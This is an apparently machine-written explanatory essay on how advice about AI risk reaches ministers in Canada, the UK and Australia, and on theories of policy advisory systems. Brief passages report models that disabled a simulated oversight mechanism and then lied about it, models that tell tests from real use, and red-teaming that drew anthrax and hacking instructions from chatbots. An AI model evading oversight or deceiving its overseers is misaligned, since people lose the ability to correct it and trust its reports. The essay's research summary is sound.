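# How technical knowledge of AI risk reaches ministers in Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia

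## Who advises a minister, and what there is to know about AI risk

In Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, ministers decide government policy on artificial intelligence (AI). They are politicians, nearly all of them members of parliament, who head government departments or help run them. Nobody expects them to be able to check a machine-learning experiment, so they depend on permanent officials, their own political staff, outside scientists and the companies that build the systems to tell them what the technology can do and what might go wrong with it. Political scientists call this set of people and bodies a policy advisory system.

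Canada and Australia adopted the Westminster system of government from Britain. The party or parties that have the support of the lower house of parliament form the government. Ministers answer to parliament for their departments, while public servants are politically neutral and stay when the government changes. Advice reaches ministers through much the same steps in all three countries, so one hypothetical decision in London can illustrate all three.

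### From an analyst's draft to cabinet

Suppose an analyst in a British department learns that a new AI model gives real help with cyberattacks, and thinks the government should consider making companies test for this before release. The analyst writes a submission, the brief on which a minister decides. *Making decisions in government*, a guide for new ministers from the Institute for Government, a think tank, lists the usual contents as the reason for asking, several options with their risks and benefits, and a recommendation. The supporting evidence normally goes in an annex, so the minister may not read all the technical detail. *Submissions of authority* (Greenway, 2017), an opinion piece by a former official, describes the typical submission as a three-page note with annexes, and adds that no minister has ever read every word of every annex.

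Greenway writes that a draft may then need clearance from the press office, finance, the scientists, statisticians and economists, the special advisers and perhaps the department's most senior official. In guidance released in 2011, the Department for Work and Pensions told its staff to set out costs, back the recommendation with evidence and consider the risks of each option. Its only example of a risk was damage to the department's reputation. Greenway thinks clearance does more to present a united department than to help the minister choose, and had seen drafts circulate for comment for months without the minister knowing that anyone was working on them. Tracey Crouch, a junior minister from 2015 to 2018, described a much faster process to the Institute for Government, with a conversation in the morning, a recommendation in the afternoon and a decision by evening. Both accounts are believable,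 because a question that one team can answer moves quickly. Decisions on rules for AI are usually slower because many parts of the department have a view on them.

A cleared submission goes to the minister's private office, the small team of officials who manage the minister's diary and papers. They control what goes into the red box, the case (now sometimes digital) of papers that the minister works through each day. According to the Institute for Government's *Ministers’ private offices*, they check the quality of the advice, summarise it and decide which papers the minister sees first. Many private secretaries add their own views. David Davis, who ran the department for leaving the European Union, complained of getting a paper of five or ten pages with a two-page summary on top, then a one-page summary, then a handwritten note. He called this "information control, departmental control,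 debate control".

Political staff also read the submission before the minister does. The Institute for Government's *Handling submissions as a special adviser* (2024) encourages them to review submissions and add comments, so the minister receives the analyst's warning with their opinions attached.

The minister can then accept the recommendation, reject it, or ask for more evidence or other options. The minister can also look beyond the paper. The Institute for Government advises ministers to talk to the officials closest to the problem and to outside experts, and some do.

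Compulsory testing of AI models would affect business, security and foreign relations, so one minister could not settle it alone. The full cabinet might discuss it, but more often a cabinet committee would, and the committee's decisions bind every minister. The minister can also use a write-round, which means writing to the committee's members to ask them to agree without a meeting. If someone objects, the cabinet's secretariat tries to negotiate an agreement. The Institute for Government observes that how well committees work depends partly on how much the prime minister cares about them. That gives some weight to the announcement of 30 November 2026, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, is setting up a cabinet committee on AI and will chair it.

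Canada and Australia have the same posts under other names.

| Role | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician in charge of a department | Secretary of state | Minister | Minister |
| Most senior official in the department | Permanent secretary | Deputy minister | Secretary |
| Minister's political staff | Special advisers | Exempt staff | Ministerial staff |
| Department serving the prime minister and cabinet | Cabinet Office | Privy Council Office | Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet |

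A Canadian deputy minister is an official, not a politician, and an Australian secretary is the counterpart of a British permanent secretary, not of a secretary of state. Civil servants staff a British minister's private office, whereas political staff mostly run ministers' offices in Ottawa and Canberra, with a few officials on loan from the department. The Victorian Public Sector Commission, which guides officials in one Australian state, tells them that they write briefs for the minister, not for the advisers, and that the head of the department is the minister's primary policy adviser.

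This is the formal route, but Craft and Halligan find in *Policy Advisory Systems* that ministers in these countries no longer rely on senior officials alone and can turn to partisan advisers, consultants and think tanks.

### Alignment, loss of control and recursive self-improvement

Most of the warnings discussed here rest on three ideas. The first is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train a system by adjusting it until it scores well on some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and the measure never quite matches what they intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written for governments, gives two examples. In one experiment, human feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing people that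 the answers were right, but no better at getting them right. In another, researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a game, always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. The error was harmless in a game, but the worry is that a system running something important could make the same kind of error.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues confine the term to severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. They name three conditions for it, none of which requires the system to be conscious. The system must be capable of undermining human control. It must tend to do so, either because it is misaligned or because someone directed it to. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity, for instance with access to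 cloud computing or authority to run code.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing better AI systems with little or no human involvement. It is relevant to loss of control because progress would no longer be limited by how fast human researchers work, and fewer people would understand what had changed from one system to the next. It is a matter of degree, since AI already does part of AI research. The disagreement is over how large that part is and how fast it is growing.

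### The evidence an official can draw on

Test results are the easiest evidence to put in a brief. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs specialists who attack AI models to find out what their safeguards let through. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, describes how they sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax, and got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. A successful attack proves that a model's safeguards can be bypassed, but a failed attack proves much less, since a better one might have worked.

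Incident reports cover what happens outside the laboratory, but the cause of an incident is often still unclear when the harm is already plain. In September 2026 the president of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gave the US Senate written testimony on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Two months later, while investigators were still at work, Burnham said that the speed and nature of a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it.

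Alignment research also provides experiments like the one with the coin, and more worrying ones. Bengio and colleagues describe models that, when told to reach a goal at all costs, disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about doing so. Forecasts are the least certain evidence. Bengio and colleagues reproduce four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress.

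That leaves the data that companies hold about their own models, including unreleased ones. The most important recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing use, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help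 from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Why this is hard to put in a brief

That finding could lose important detail as it passes through the layers of summary that Davis described. A ten-page briefing can include all of it. In a one-page version, one official might write that AI has doubled the pace of progress at a leading AI company, while a more cautious colleague might write that the speed-up could be as little as a tenth. Neither would have made anything up, but the two summaries would give a minister very different pictures.

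The material also goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2025 and published in February 2026. They reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, AISI had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled hacker 20 hours. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks are different, but an official who briefed from the February report that summer would still have been describing an earlier generation of systems. The report's statement that current systems could not bring about loss of control is just as old. If a submission spends months in clearance, some of its facts will be out of date by the time it reaches the minister, and the problem is greater for legislation, which takes years.

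Developers control access to much of the evidence about AI risk. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Companies also have sound reasons to protect trade secrets and security. In either case, officials have a conclusion to pass on without most of the evidence for it. Governments with their own experts still face this problem. According to the New York Times, AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained, and the institute shares much of its own work only with certain agencies and companies.

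Experts disagree about AI risk, and differences in the evidence they have seen only partly explain why. Some think loss of control could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others think loss of control is itself implausible. Bengio and colleagues attribute this split to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. But METR had a private version of Anthropic's report and much of the company's internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the line Anthropic had drawn as an early warning. A minister could reasonably find the review both reassuring and alarming.

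The hardest problem for advisers is that the worst outcomes have never happened. Officials who brief on floods can consult a century of records. Severe loss of control has no record from which to estimate a frequency, so advisers rely on experiments, models and argument. Testing is of limited help, because AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. At the end of November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), used *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* to brief the prime minister on the growing risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute judged that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

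That kind of statement fits badly into a submission. Greenway thinks submissions are perfect for bounded questions, such as which of three ways to amend a regulation is legal, but that for highly uncertain questions, a short list of options with risks attached is little better than guessing. Bengio and colleagues say ministers face an "evidence dilemma" because rules made too early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed.

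### Unheard or outweighed

A government may do nothing about the analyst's warning because the warning never reached the minister. The draft may have stalled in clearance, the one-page summary may have left out the main point, or the paper may have stayed at the bottom of the red box until it was too late to act. In these cases the advisory system failed. But the minister may also have read and understood the warning, and decided that the cost to industry or a quarrel with an ally mattered more. That may be a terrible decision, but it is the kind ministers are there to make. Patrick McLoughlin, a former British cabinet minister, described the job as looking at the options and "taking a political decision on them".

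Better channels and more technical staff can help when a warning fails to reach the minister. They do little when the minister heard the warning but other considerations outweighed it, which leaves persuasion, public pressure or an election. People who care about a risk tend to assume that anyone who really understood it would have acted, so they blame poor communication for any decision they dislike.

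The written record is the best evidence of whether a minister rejected a warning or never heard it. The Victorian Public Sector Commission gives as a reason for written briefings that they preserve both the advice and the decision. A signed submission proves that the paper reached the minister's desk, but not that the minister read and understood the annex, and outsiders seldom see the papers until years later. Sometimes a minister hears a weakened version of the warning and rejects that. Such a warning counts as unheard to the extent that the missing part might have changed the decision.

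Sometimes a minister's public statement shows that a warning has reached them. Burnham's statement of 30 November shows that the British prime minister has heard the warning about recursive self-improvement. If his government later decides against binding rules for AI companies, the reason will not be that he wasn't told.

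## Theories of the policy advisory system

Political scientists have spent about forty years trying to explain why ministers listen to some advisers and not to others. *Externalisation and politicisation in policy advisory systems* (Diamond, 2018) traces the term "policy advisory system" to a book that William Plowden edited in 1987, and credits John Halligan, an Australian scholar of public administration, with developing the idea. Earlier researchers had mostly studied one kind of adviser at a time, such as departmental analysts or think tanks, but advisers affect one another. A scientist's report may have little influence until a minister's aide takes it up, and an official may write more cautiously knowing that the minister has also hired a consultant.

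In early models, advice worked as a market in which universities and statistical agencies produced knowledge, brokers such as research staff and think tanks repackaged it, and ministers and senior officials consumed it. An analyst who turns a test result into a submission is a broker in this sense. Researchers generally assumed that the advisers closest to the minister had the most influence, and Halligan built on that assumption.

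### Location and control

In a 1995 chapter, Halligan classified sources of advice by their location and by how much control the government has over them. *Looking back and thinking ahead* (Craft and Halligan, 2015) reprints the resulting grid. The version below is slightly shortened, with AI examples added in italics. Central agencies are the departments around the prime minister and the treasury that coordinate and check the others.

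| Location | High government control | Low government control |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Senior departmental advisers; central agency advisers; strategic policy units; *safety institute run as part of a department* | Officials in posts created by statute |
| Elsewhere in government | Ministers' and prime ministers' offices; temporary policy units; parliaments such as the House of Commons; *special adviser; parliamentary committee* | Permanent advisory units; statutory authorities; legislatures such as the US Congress; *safety institute with its own legal standing* |
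| Outside government | Companies and non-governmental organisations on contract; *AI company or university scientist on contract* | Trade unions; interest groups; community groups; *AI company or university scientist acting independently* |

Halligan's grid puts parliamentary committees in the high-control column because a Westminster government can usually count on a majority in the lower house, while an American president cannot direct Congress. This overstates the government's control over some committees. Craft and Halligan point out that the select committees of the British House of Commons gained importance between 2010 and 2015, after a change in their rules, and that the Australian Senate can influence policy debates through its committees' reports. The grid has no entry for university scientists or for companies that know more about a technology than the government does. The closest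 is "interest groups", which describes both poorly.

The argument behind the grid is that governments can control insiders more easily than outsiders, so insiders have more say in government decisions. If that is right, a safety institute inside a department is likely to get its warnings to the minister, while a university scientist with the same evidence is unlikely to do so unless the government hires or appoints them.

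Halligan also observed that the sources a government controls most are the most likely to offer advice it finds acceptable. An institute whose budget depends on a minister who wants AI investment has a reason to tone down its findings. A tenured professor has much less reason to, but also has much less access to the minister. The frankest warnings about AI are therefore likely to come from the people with the least access, and the warnings that reach the minister are likely to be milder. The frank letter that AISI's directors sent to Burnham is one counterexample, since they were insiders.

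Halligan took the conventional wisdom to be that a good system has a professional public service, a political unit for the minister, and a third opinion from elsewhere in government, such as a central agency. That third opinion would be particularly useful for AI risk, because somebody has to be able to tell the minister whether a one-page summary of METR's work is fair, and neither the department that wrote it nor a political aide is well placed to do so.

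He concluded that other bodies inside government had "expanded at the expense of the internal public service", and that suppliers of advice outside government were gaining ground on both.

### What the advice is about

In *Policy formulation, governance shifts and policy influence* (2012), Jonathan Craft and Michael Howlett, two political scientists in Canada, proposed sorting advice by its content because they thought location explained too little. Models like Halligan's assumed that advice became more technical closer to the minister, with insiders supplying expertise and outsiders supplying opinions. But consultants and academics outside government do a great deal of technical analysis, and political aides inside it do not.

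They distinguished substantive advice, about what a policy should contain (for instance, which AI models companies should have to test), from procedural advice, about how to get a policy made, including whom to consult and when to go to cabinet. They also distinguished short-term, reactive advice from long-term, anticipatory advice, which the Australian scholar Scott Prasser had called "hot" and "cold" advice. In his account, cold advice is based on research, comes from neutral people and is meant to find the best solution, while hot advice is based on fragments of information and gossip and is meant to win.

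The grid below again has AI examples in italics.

| | Short-term and reactive | Long-term and anticipatory |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Political parties; parliamentary committees; regulators; political advisers; lobbyists; pollsters; *parliamentary committee; special adviser; AI company lobbying on a bill* | Heads of departments; central agencies; royal commissions; international organisations |
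| Substantive | Cabinet colleagues; ministers' political staff; crisis consultants; lobbyists; media; *special adviser; safety institute or AI company during an incident* | Statistical agencies; senior departmental advisers; strategic policy units; royal commissions; think tanks; scientific and academic advisers; *safety institute; university scientist; AI company publishing research* |

On this account, advice has influence when it is the kind that suits the issue the government is facing. Nearly all advice on loss of control belongs in the bottom right cell. It should carry weight when a government is considering what rules AI will need in ten years, but very little when it is deciding what to announce that day, which ministers do far more often.

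Craft and Howlett's theory gives some reason to doubt that an incident will get long-term warnings a hearing. After a cyberattack, the issue becomes a crisis, and the advisers suited to it are political staff, crisis consultants and lobbyists. Experts who want to be heard then have to turn "cold" (long-term) advice into "hot" (short-term) advice. That is easy with a test showing that a chatbot on sale today gives instructions for making anthrax, but much harder with an experiment about a program that collects coins. If the theory is right, evidence on misuse and hacking should get further inside government than evidence on alignment, even where specialists regard alignment as the bigger problem. The difference should be visible in what officials put on the first page of a submission and what they leave for the annex.

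One weakness of the grid is that Craft and Howlett fill it mostly with advisers, while their argument is about advice, and one adviser may give several kinds. Lobbyists appear in both of the short-term cells, and royal commissions in both of the long-term ones. Parliamentary committees appear only under short-term procedural advice, although a committee can spend a year on an inquiry into the substance of a technology. An AI company could fit in almost any cell, since it may both publish research on alignment and lobby against a clause in a bill.

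### Externalisation and politicisation

Both grids describe an advisory system at a single point in time. *The dual dynamics of policy advisory systems* (Craft and Howlett, 2013) names two forces that change such a system over time. Externalisation is the extent to which actors outside government exercise influence. Politicisation is the extent to which partisan advice has displaced the non-partisan advice of public servants.

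They illustrate the result with a contrast drawn by the Canadian scholar Michael Prince. In the older ideal, officials who know their field speak truth to power. They give ministers candid advice in private and are mostly trusted. In the newer one, generalist managers share influence with aides, consultants, lobbyists and think tanks, and are more guarded in what they tell the minister. Both are idealised, and the candid official was probably not typical even in the 1970s, but the newer picture resembles the clearance process that Greenway describes.

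Craft and Howlett collect several explanations for externalisation. Politicians may want to break what they see as the public service's monopoly on advice. They may have lost confidence that officials can handle very complicated problems, or years of public sector reform may have left officials less able to give timely advice. There may also be more people outside government with advice to offer. Diamond, who studied British policy-making from 2010 to 2015, concludes that the process became more fragmented and that ministers may have made themselves less able to deal with intractable problems, even while achieving their political goals.

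None of these explanations quite fits AI, because they describe advice moving out of the public service. Much of the knowledge about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, began in companies and universities and was never in the public service. Whether AI counts as externalisation depends on the definition. Craft and Howlett measure externalisation by outside influence, which makes AI policy highly externalised. Arnošt Veselý, a Czech scholar, defines it as the shift of advisory work out of the bureaucracy. Under his definition, a government that sets up a safety institute is doing the opposite, because it is bringing expertise in.

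Politicisation also has several meanings, including appointing senior officials for their politics and interfering politically with the advice that officials give. Chris Eichbaum and Richard Shaw, who studied New Zealand, divide this interference into two types. Procedural politicisation makes it harder for officials to give frank advice, for example when a political adviser comes between them and the minister. Substantive politicisation lets partisan considerations influence the content of the advice. A special adviser who told the analyst's team not to send its warning about cyberattacks until after an investment summit would be engaging in the procedural type. Getting the team to delete a sentence because it made the government's industrial strategy look bad would be substantive. Political staff also do much that is neither, such as bringing together advice from different sources for the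 minister.

Externalisation and politicisation together are worse for long-term advice on AI risk than either alone. Externalisation should bring ministers more warnings and more reassurances from people with something to sell. Politicisation should mean that the people choosing between these messages give priority to the next election. A minister could then hear more about AI risk than ever before and still have nobody nearby who can judge which claims to believe.

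### Three countries, different sequences

Craft and Halligan then compared the Westminster countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) to see whether the two labels apply. Their 2015 paper finds some shared trends, above all a decline in policy capacity (a department's ability to obtain, understand and use knowledge when it makes policy). Their *Advising Governments in the Westminster Tradition* (2020) finds evidence of both externalisation and politicisation, but with important differences in how, when and why each system changed.

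The three countries differ most plainly in their number of political staff. According to the 2015 paper, Canada had 566 in 2014, Australia 470 in 2007 and Britain 114 in 2013. The counts are from different years, but Britain's is too far below the others for that to matter. Prime ministers in Canada and Australia also have more say over who runs a department than those in Britain. Britain reorganised the centre of government more often than Canada did. It set up a Central Policy Review Staff in the 1970s, further policy and strategy units in the 1990s and implementation task forces in 2015, while Canada's Privy Council Office kept much the same organisation throughout.

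External advice has also developed differently in the three countries. Marciano and Craft (2023), in *Theorising policy advisory system management*, report that the Australian federal government's use of consultants for policy work rose continuously while in-house staffing stagnated. They describe think tanks as a less regular part of policy-making in Canada than in Britain or Australia. They also find that parliamentary committees have had some influence in Britain and Australia, but that Canada's have been largely ineffective as sources of advice, with some exceptions in the Senate.

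The part most relevant to AI safety is how the countries treat independent advisers. Canada's National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy advised the government on sustainable development for 25 years, until the government closed it in 2012. The environment minister said that the internet had made such advice available from many other places. According to Craft and Halligan, senior ministers were also on record as saying that the Round Table's advice did not suit a government opposed to a carbon tax. The advice had reached ministers and they understood it, but they closed the body that provided it because they disliked what it said.

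Advisers can also lose access because they are independent. In 2008 Canada created a Parliamentary Budget Officer, with a mandate in law, to give parliament its own analysis of the public finances. The office came into conflict with the government, whose side accused it of partisanship, while critics accused the government of withholding basic information from it. A safety institute with the same legal protection could face similar problems, and it would need information from companies as well as from ministers.

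These differences affect where a long-term warning about AI has its best chance in each country. In Canada, it probably needs the support of the political staff around the minister or the prime minister, because a committee hearing is unlikely to have much effect. Australia has similar political staffs, but its Senate committees offer another route. So does the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises on long-term economic questions, though it works mostly on subjects the government refers to it. In the United Kingdom, a warning depends more on civil servants and can also go through select committees. A new British unit close to the prime minister is easy to create, but past experience suggests it may not outlast the prime minister who wanted it.

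*Advising Governments in the Westminster Tradition* compares these advisory systems and finds that they change gradually and from within. If that continues, they will take a decade or more to adapt to AI, while the models that advisers need to understand change every few months.

### Who manages the system

Governments can also shape the advice they receive by hiring officials, closing advisory bodies, commissioning consultants or appointing an inquiry. Marciano and Craft argue that Halligan's idea of control is too narrow to describe such choices, because governments sometimes leave alone sources of advice they could control and sometimes try to manage others they cannot. Marciano and Craft distinguish a government's willingness to get involved from its discretion, meaning the authority and resources it has to make a difference, and combine the two to identify four forms of management.

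| | Government has the power to change the system | Government lacks the power |
|---|---|---|
| Government gets involved | Authoritative: Canada closes the National Round Table | Dependent: British departments buy in advice on leaving the European Union |
| Government stays out | Laissez-faire: the existing arrangements carry on | Absent: private bodies set standards by themselves |

British departments showed dependence in 2019, when they lacked the staff to plan for leaving the European Union without a deal and spent almost £100 million on outside advice about it. Dependence can also reinforce itself, because a department that buys advice every year has less reason to train its own staff and so has to buy again. As an example of absent management, Marciano and Craft cite an environmental product label that the Canadian government started and later handed to a private company. They expect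 absent management where most of the relevant knowledge is outside government, which fairly describes frontier AI.

A single government can use several forms at once. The cabinet committee on AI that Burnham announced is authoritative management, since a prime minister can create one at will. His government is dependent on AI companies for information about what happens inside them, since AISI and outside evaluators such as METR see only what the companies agree to show them.

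If Marciano and Craft are right, a government will hear only the long-term warnings that companies are willing to share, until it gains a legal right to the information or enough expertise of its own to do without it. A safety institute is an attempt to gain that expertise. The legal right is harder to obtain, particularly for Canada and Australia, because most leading developers are American.

Laissez-faire can be difficult to tell from absent management, and politicians may prefer the ambiguity. A minister who says that the government cannot find out what a company knows may be describing a real limit on its power. But if the government has a majority and could pass a law requiring disclosure, it has chosen to stay out because it decided that the disadvantages of intervening are too great.

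### How well the theory holds up

The most basic difficulty is that nobody has a good measure of influence. *What makes for good policy advice*, a research summary from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), still treats who is influential as an open question. Spending is easier to measure, but Craft and Halligan quote the political scientist Denis Saint-Martin's warning that there is "no direct and simple causal link" between spending more on consultants and consultants having more influence. A minister may pay for a report to justify a decision already made. Agreement between advice and policy is also weak evidence of influence, since the minister may have reached the same view alone or heard it from several others. Influence is even harder to trace in AI policy because companies, scientists and officials often cite the same few experiments.

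The categories also describe better than they explain. If a government acts on one warning and ignores another, saying that only the first fitted the issue merely restates the outcome, unless someone defined the fit in advance. Marciano and Craft acknowledge that they chose well-known cases because the evidence was convenient and that they relied on other scholars' accounts, and they do not claim to have shown causation. Even the descriptions can conflict. Craft and Halligan wrote in 2015 that Australia had stopped relying on royal commissions in the 1980s and used them only occasionally, whereas Marciano and Craft name Australia as the exception to a steep decline in their use.

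A safety institute poses a different problem for Halligan's grid. Such an institute might be legally part of a government department, recruit its researchers from AI companies, and need those companies' permission to test unreleased models. Its staff would be public servants who might return to industry in two years. The grid would place it inside government under high control, but the minister could not make it find out what companies keep secret. In some respects the companies would have more control over it than the minister. Calling it an outside body would also be wrong because, unlike most university laboratories, it could write directly to the prime minister and expect a reply.

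Craft and Howlett could reasonably reply that they had already called the line between inside and outside blurred. Craft and Halligan went further in their book, dropping the earlier definition of an advisory system as an "interlocking" set of actors because some advisers work against each other. They described it instead as an assemblage of advisory units and practices that exists at a given time. This looser definition covers a hybrid institute, but it also covers nearly everything else, so it is hard to imagine evidence against it. Their book is the most thorough comparison of the three countries, but it does not examine in detail the academics, chief science advisers and lobbyists who carry much of the advice on AI risk. Comparable data on them were lacking.

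Jonathan Craft and Matt Wilder offered a better reply in a 2017 article, *Catching a Second Wave*, whose subtitle refers to context and compatibility. They wanted researchers to study advisory systems within particular policy fields instead of describing one system for a whole country. Halligan had already suspected that scientists and mainstream policy specialists give advice through different structures. On this approach, the advisory system for AI may differ from the one for pensions, and a researcher would start by finding out who has access to unreleased models and whose judgement ministers accept. The researcher would also judge compatibility within that field. A proposal to test models before release may be compatible with what AI officials and companies already think reasonable, while a proposal to stop training them may not be, whoever makes it.

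This deals with the hybrid institute fairly well, because the institute's place depends on its actual relationships with companies and ministers rather than its location. Craft, Head and Howlett take a similar approach in *Expertise, policy advice, and policy advisory systems*, where they propose authority as one lens for studying advice. An institute's authority may come from being the only body in the country that has tested a model, which neither grid would show.

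Craft and Wilder's approach makes it harder to generalize. If every field has its own advisory system, then findings about climate or pensions are weak evidence about AI, and researchers have to repeat the work for each country. The older theories at least make testable claims. For example, a researcher could take two findings of similar strength, one on hacking and one on alignment, and trace both through a single department's submissions. If the alignment finding got as far as the hacking finding, with its caveats intact, that would be evidence against Craft and Howlett's account of influence.

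## What political staff do with technical advice

A researcher tracing a finding about hacking and one about alignment through a department would need to watch the minister's political staff closely. They comment on finished submissions and often influence a policy before officials have written anything down. Few of them seem to have scientific training, and they have no formal power to make decisions.

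### Legal status and numbers

Special advisers in the United Kingdom are temporary civil servants chosen by ministers. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 exempts them from the rules that make other officials stay politically impartial and compete for their posts. The code of conduct required by the Act bars them from authorising public spending, managing permanent civil servants or using a minister's legal powers. They may comment on the advice that officials are preparing for a minister, but may not suppress or replace it. New advisers also need security clearance, at a level that depends on the job, according to the Institute for Government. An adviser with only basic clearance could not read the classified part of a brief on AI and biological weapons.

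Canadian ministers hire their exempt staff under section 128 of the Public Service Employment Act. These staff are called exempt because they are not subject to competitive hiring or the duty to be non-partisan. Under the Treasury Board's *Policies for Ministers' Offices*, they may pass on the minister's instructions to officials, but they may not give instructions of their own or act formally as the minister's delegate. In Australia, ministers employ staff under the Members of Parliament (Staff) Act 1984, and in practice the prime minister decides how many each minister gets. The code of conduct for Australian ministerial staff likewise says that they cannot direct public servants in their own right.

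So when an adviser in any of the three countries tells the analyst's team to drop compulsory testing, the team may have no way to find out whether the adviser is relaying the minister's wishes or overstepping their role.

The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026) lists 159 special advisers on 31 March 2026, of whom 54 served the prime minister and five the technology secretary. The total was a record, as Dunton (2026) points out in *Spad numbers rocket to all-time high under Starmer*, and 29 higher than a year earlier. These figures describe Keir Starmer's team, not Burnham's, because an adviser's appointment ends when the minister leaves office. For Canada, Wilson (2015), in *A Profile of Ministerial Policy Staff in the Government of Canada*, gives 561 full-time staff in March 2014, including those in the Prime Minister's Office. About a fifth of exempt staff worked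 as policy advisers. For Australia, Craft and Halligan give a figure of 470, which dates from 2007.

The British list of advisers gives their names, ministers and pay but not their qualifications or policy briefs, so readers can't tell from it how many could follow a machine-learning paper. The technology secretary's five advisers also had to cover research funding and online safety.

R. Paul Wilson, a political scientist and former director of policy in the Canadian Prime Minister's Office, used LinkedIn to research the backgrounds of senior policy staff. He identified 64 who held their posts in 2012 and 2013, and found degree information for 49. All 49 had a bachelor's degree and 45% had a master's, most often in politics, law, history or international relations. Only one had specialised in a science. Some ministers did hire people whose training suited the department. Both senior policy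 advisers to the justice minister had law degrees, and three of the four at foreign affairs had relevant master's degrees. A technology minister could likewise hire computer scientists, but an adviser has to cover everything the minister deals with, and Wilson thinks it is easy to overrate specialist knowledge in the job. His respondents seemed to agree. When he asked which skills were most useful, 42% mentioned getting on with people and 13% mentioned knowledge of the policy field.

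### One submission, four kinds of work

Jonathan Craft, who co-developed the theory that advice has influence when it suits the issue, has also studied what political staff do. Craft (2015) combined earlier approaches into a framework with four kinds of policy work, which he calls buffering, bridging, moving and shaping. Buffering and bridging concern the advice a minister receives, while moving and shaping concern how the policy is developed. He applied the framework in a book, *Backrooms and Beyond* (2016), for which he interviewed more than 65 ministers, political advisers and officials in Ottawa and two Canadian provinces.

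Suppose the analyst's team recommends a law requiring companies to test frontier AI models before release, to check whether they can help with cyberattacks and whether they show signs of misalignment. A political adviser receives the submission.

Buffering means that the adviser gives the minister policy advice directly, alongside the officials' advice. The adviser might attach a note to the officials' submission saying that the party promised AI companies no new rules this year, but that voters like the idea of testing. An adviser who knew the field could also make a technical point, such as that tests for misalignment are not yet reliable enough to write into law. The minister gets both the submission and the note and can compare them.

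Bridging means connecting the minister with advice from other people. The adviser might ring the finance minister's staff, two AI companies and a university scientist, and report their views without offering an opinion. If the adviser rings only the companies, the minister will hear a lot about the cost of testing and little about the reasons for it. ANZSOG's *Ministerial advisers and policy making* (2024), which summarises a later chapter by Craft, also counts blocking as part of bridging. Advisers sometimes keep officials' advice from ministers, either because the minister wants them to or without any such instruction.

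"Moving" a proposal means working on the process by which it becomes policy. The adviser could win over the finance minister's staff before the write-round and find time for a bill, or could let the proposal wait. Wilson's *The Inter-Executive Activity of Ministerial Policy Advisers in the Government of Canada* describes how this worked under Stephen Harper, prime minister from 2006 to 2015. From about 2009, the Prime Minister's Office held weekly meetings at which one minister's staff explained a coming cabinet item to the policy directors of the other ministers on the committee. Those ministers had usually not read the papers yet, and when they did, they also had a political memo from their own staff. Under this system, most of the ministers deciding on AI testing would have learned about it partly from a generalist who had heard another adviser explain it a few days earlier.

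Shaping means changing the content of the options while officials are still developing them. An adviser can do this for technical reasons, such as noticing that the proposed definition of a frontier model would cover a university's research system, or for partisan ones, such as replacing the legal duty with a voluntary code because the party's platform promised light regulation. The adviser might also suggest dropping the misalignment tests, which are hard to explain, and keeping the hacking tests.

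Shaping is probably the most dangerous of the four for a technical warning, because it changes the officials' own paper. Officials can refuse to make the change. But if they agree to drop the misalignment tests, the submission still reaches the minister on time, and the minister may accept its recommendation and approve the law in the belief that it covers the risks specialists worry about most.

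Craft is more positive, arguing in Canadian Government Executive's *Partisan advisers and the politics of policy work in Canada* that buffering and bridging expose advice to challenge and add to the analysis. He also found large differences between governments. Staff in Ottawa were heavily involved in developing policy, while those in New Brunswick mostly gave advice. His interviews are good evidence of what advisers do, but not of whether ministers made better decisions as a result.

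### What officials and advisers report

The most direct evidence on blocking comes from New Zealand. *From ménage à trois back to pas de deux* (Shaw and Eichbaum, 2020) compares surveys of public servants from 2005 (188 responses) and 2017 (640 responses). The table gives the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed with some of the statements.

| Statement | 2005 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers prevent departmental advice from reaching ministers | 15 | 31 |
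| Advisers hinder officials' access to ministers | 22 | 32 |
| Advisers try to keep certain items off the policy agenda | 48 | 48 |
| Advisers help interest groups take part in policy | 42 | 40 |
| Advisers make a positive contribution to the policy process | 52 | 45 |

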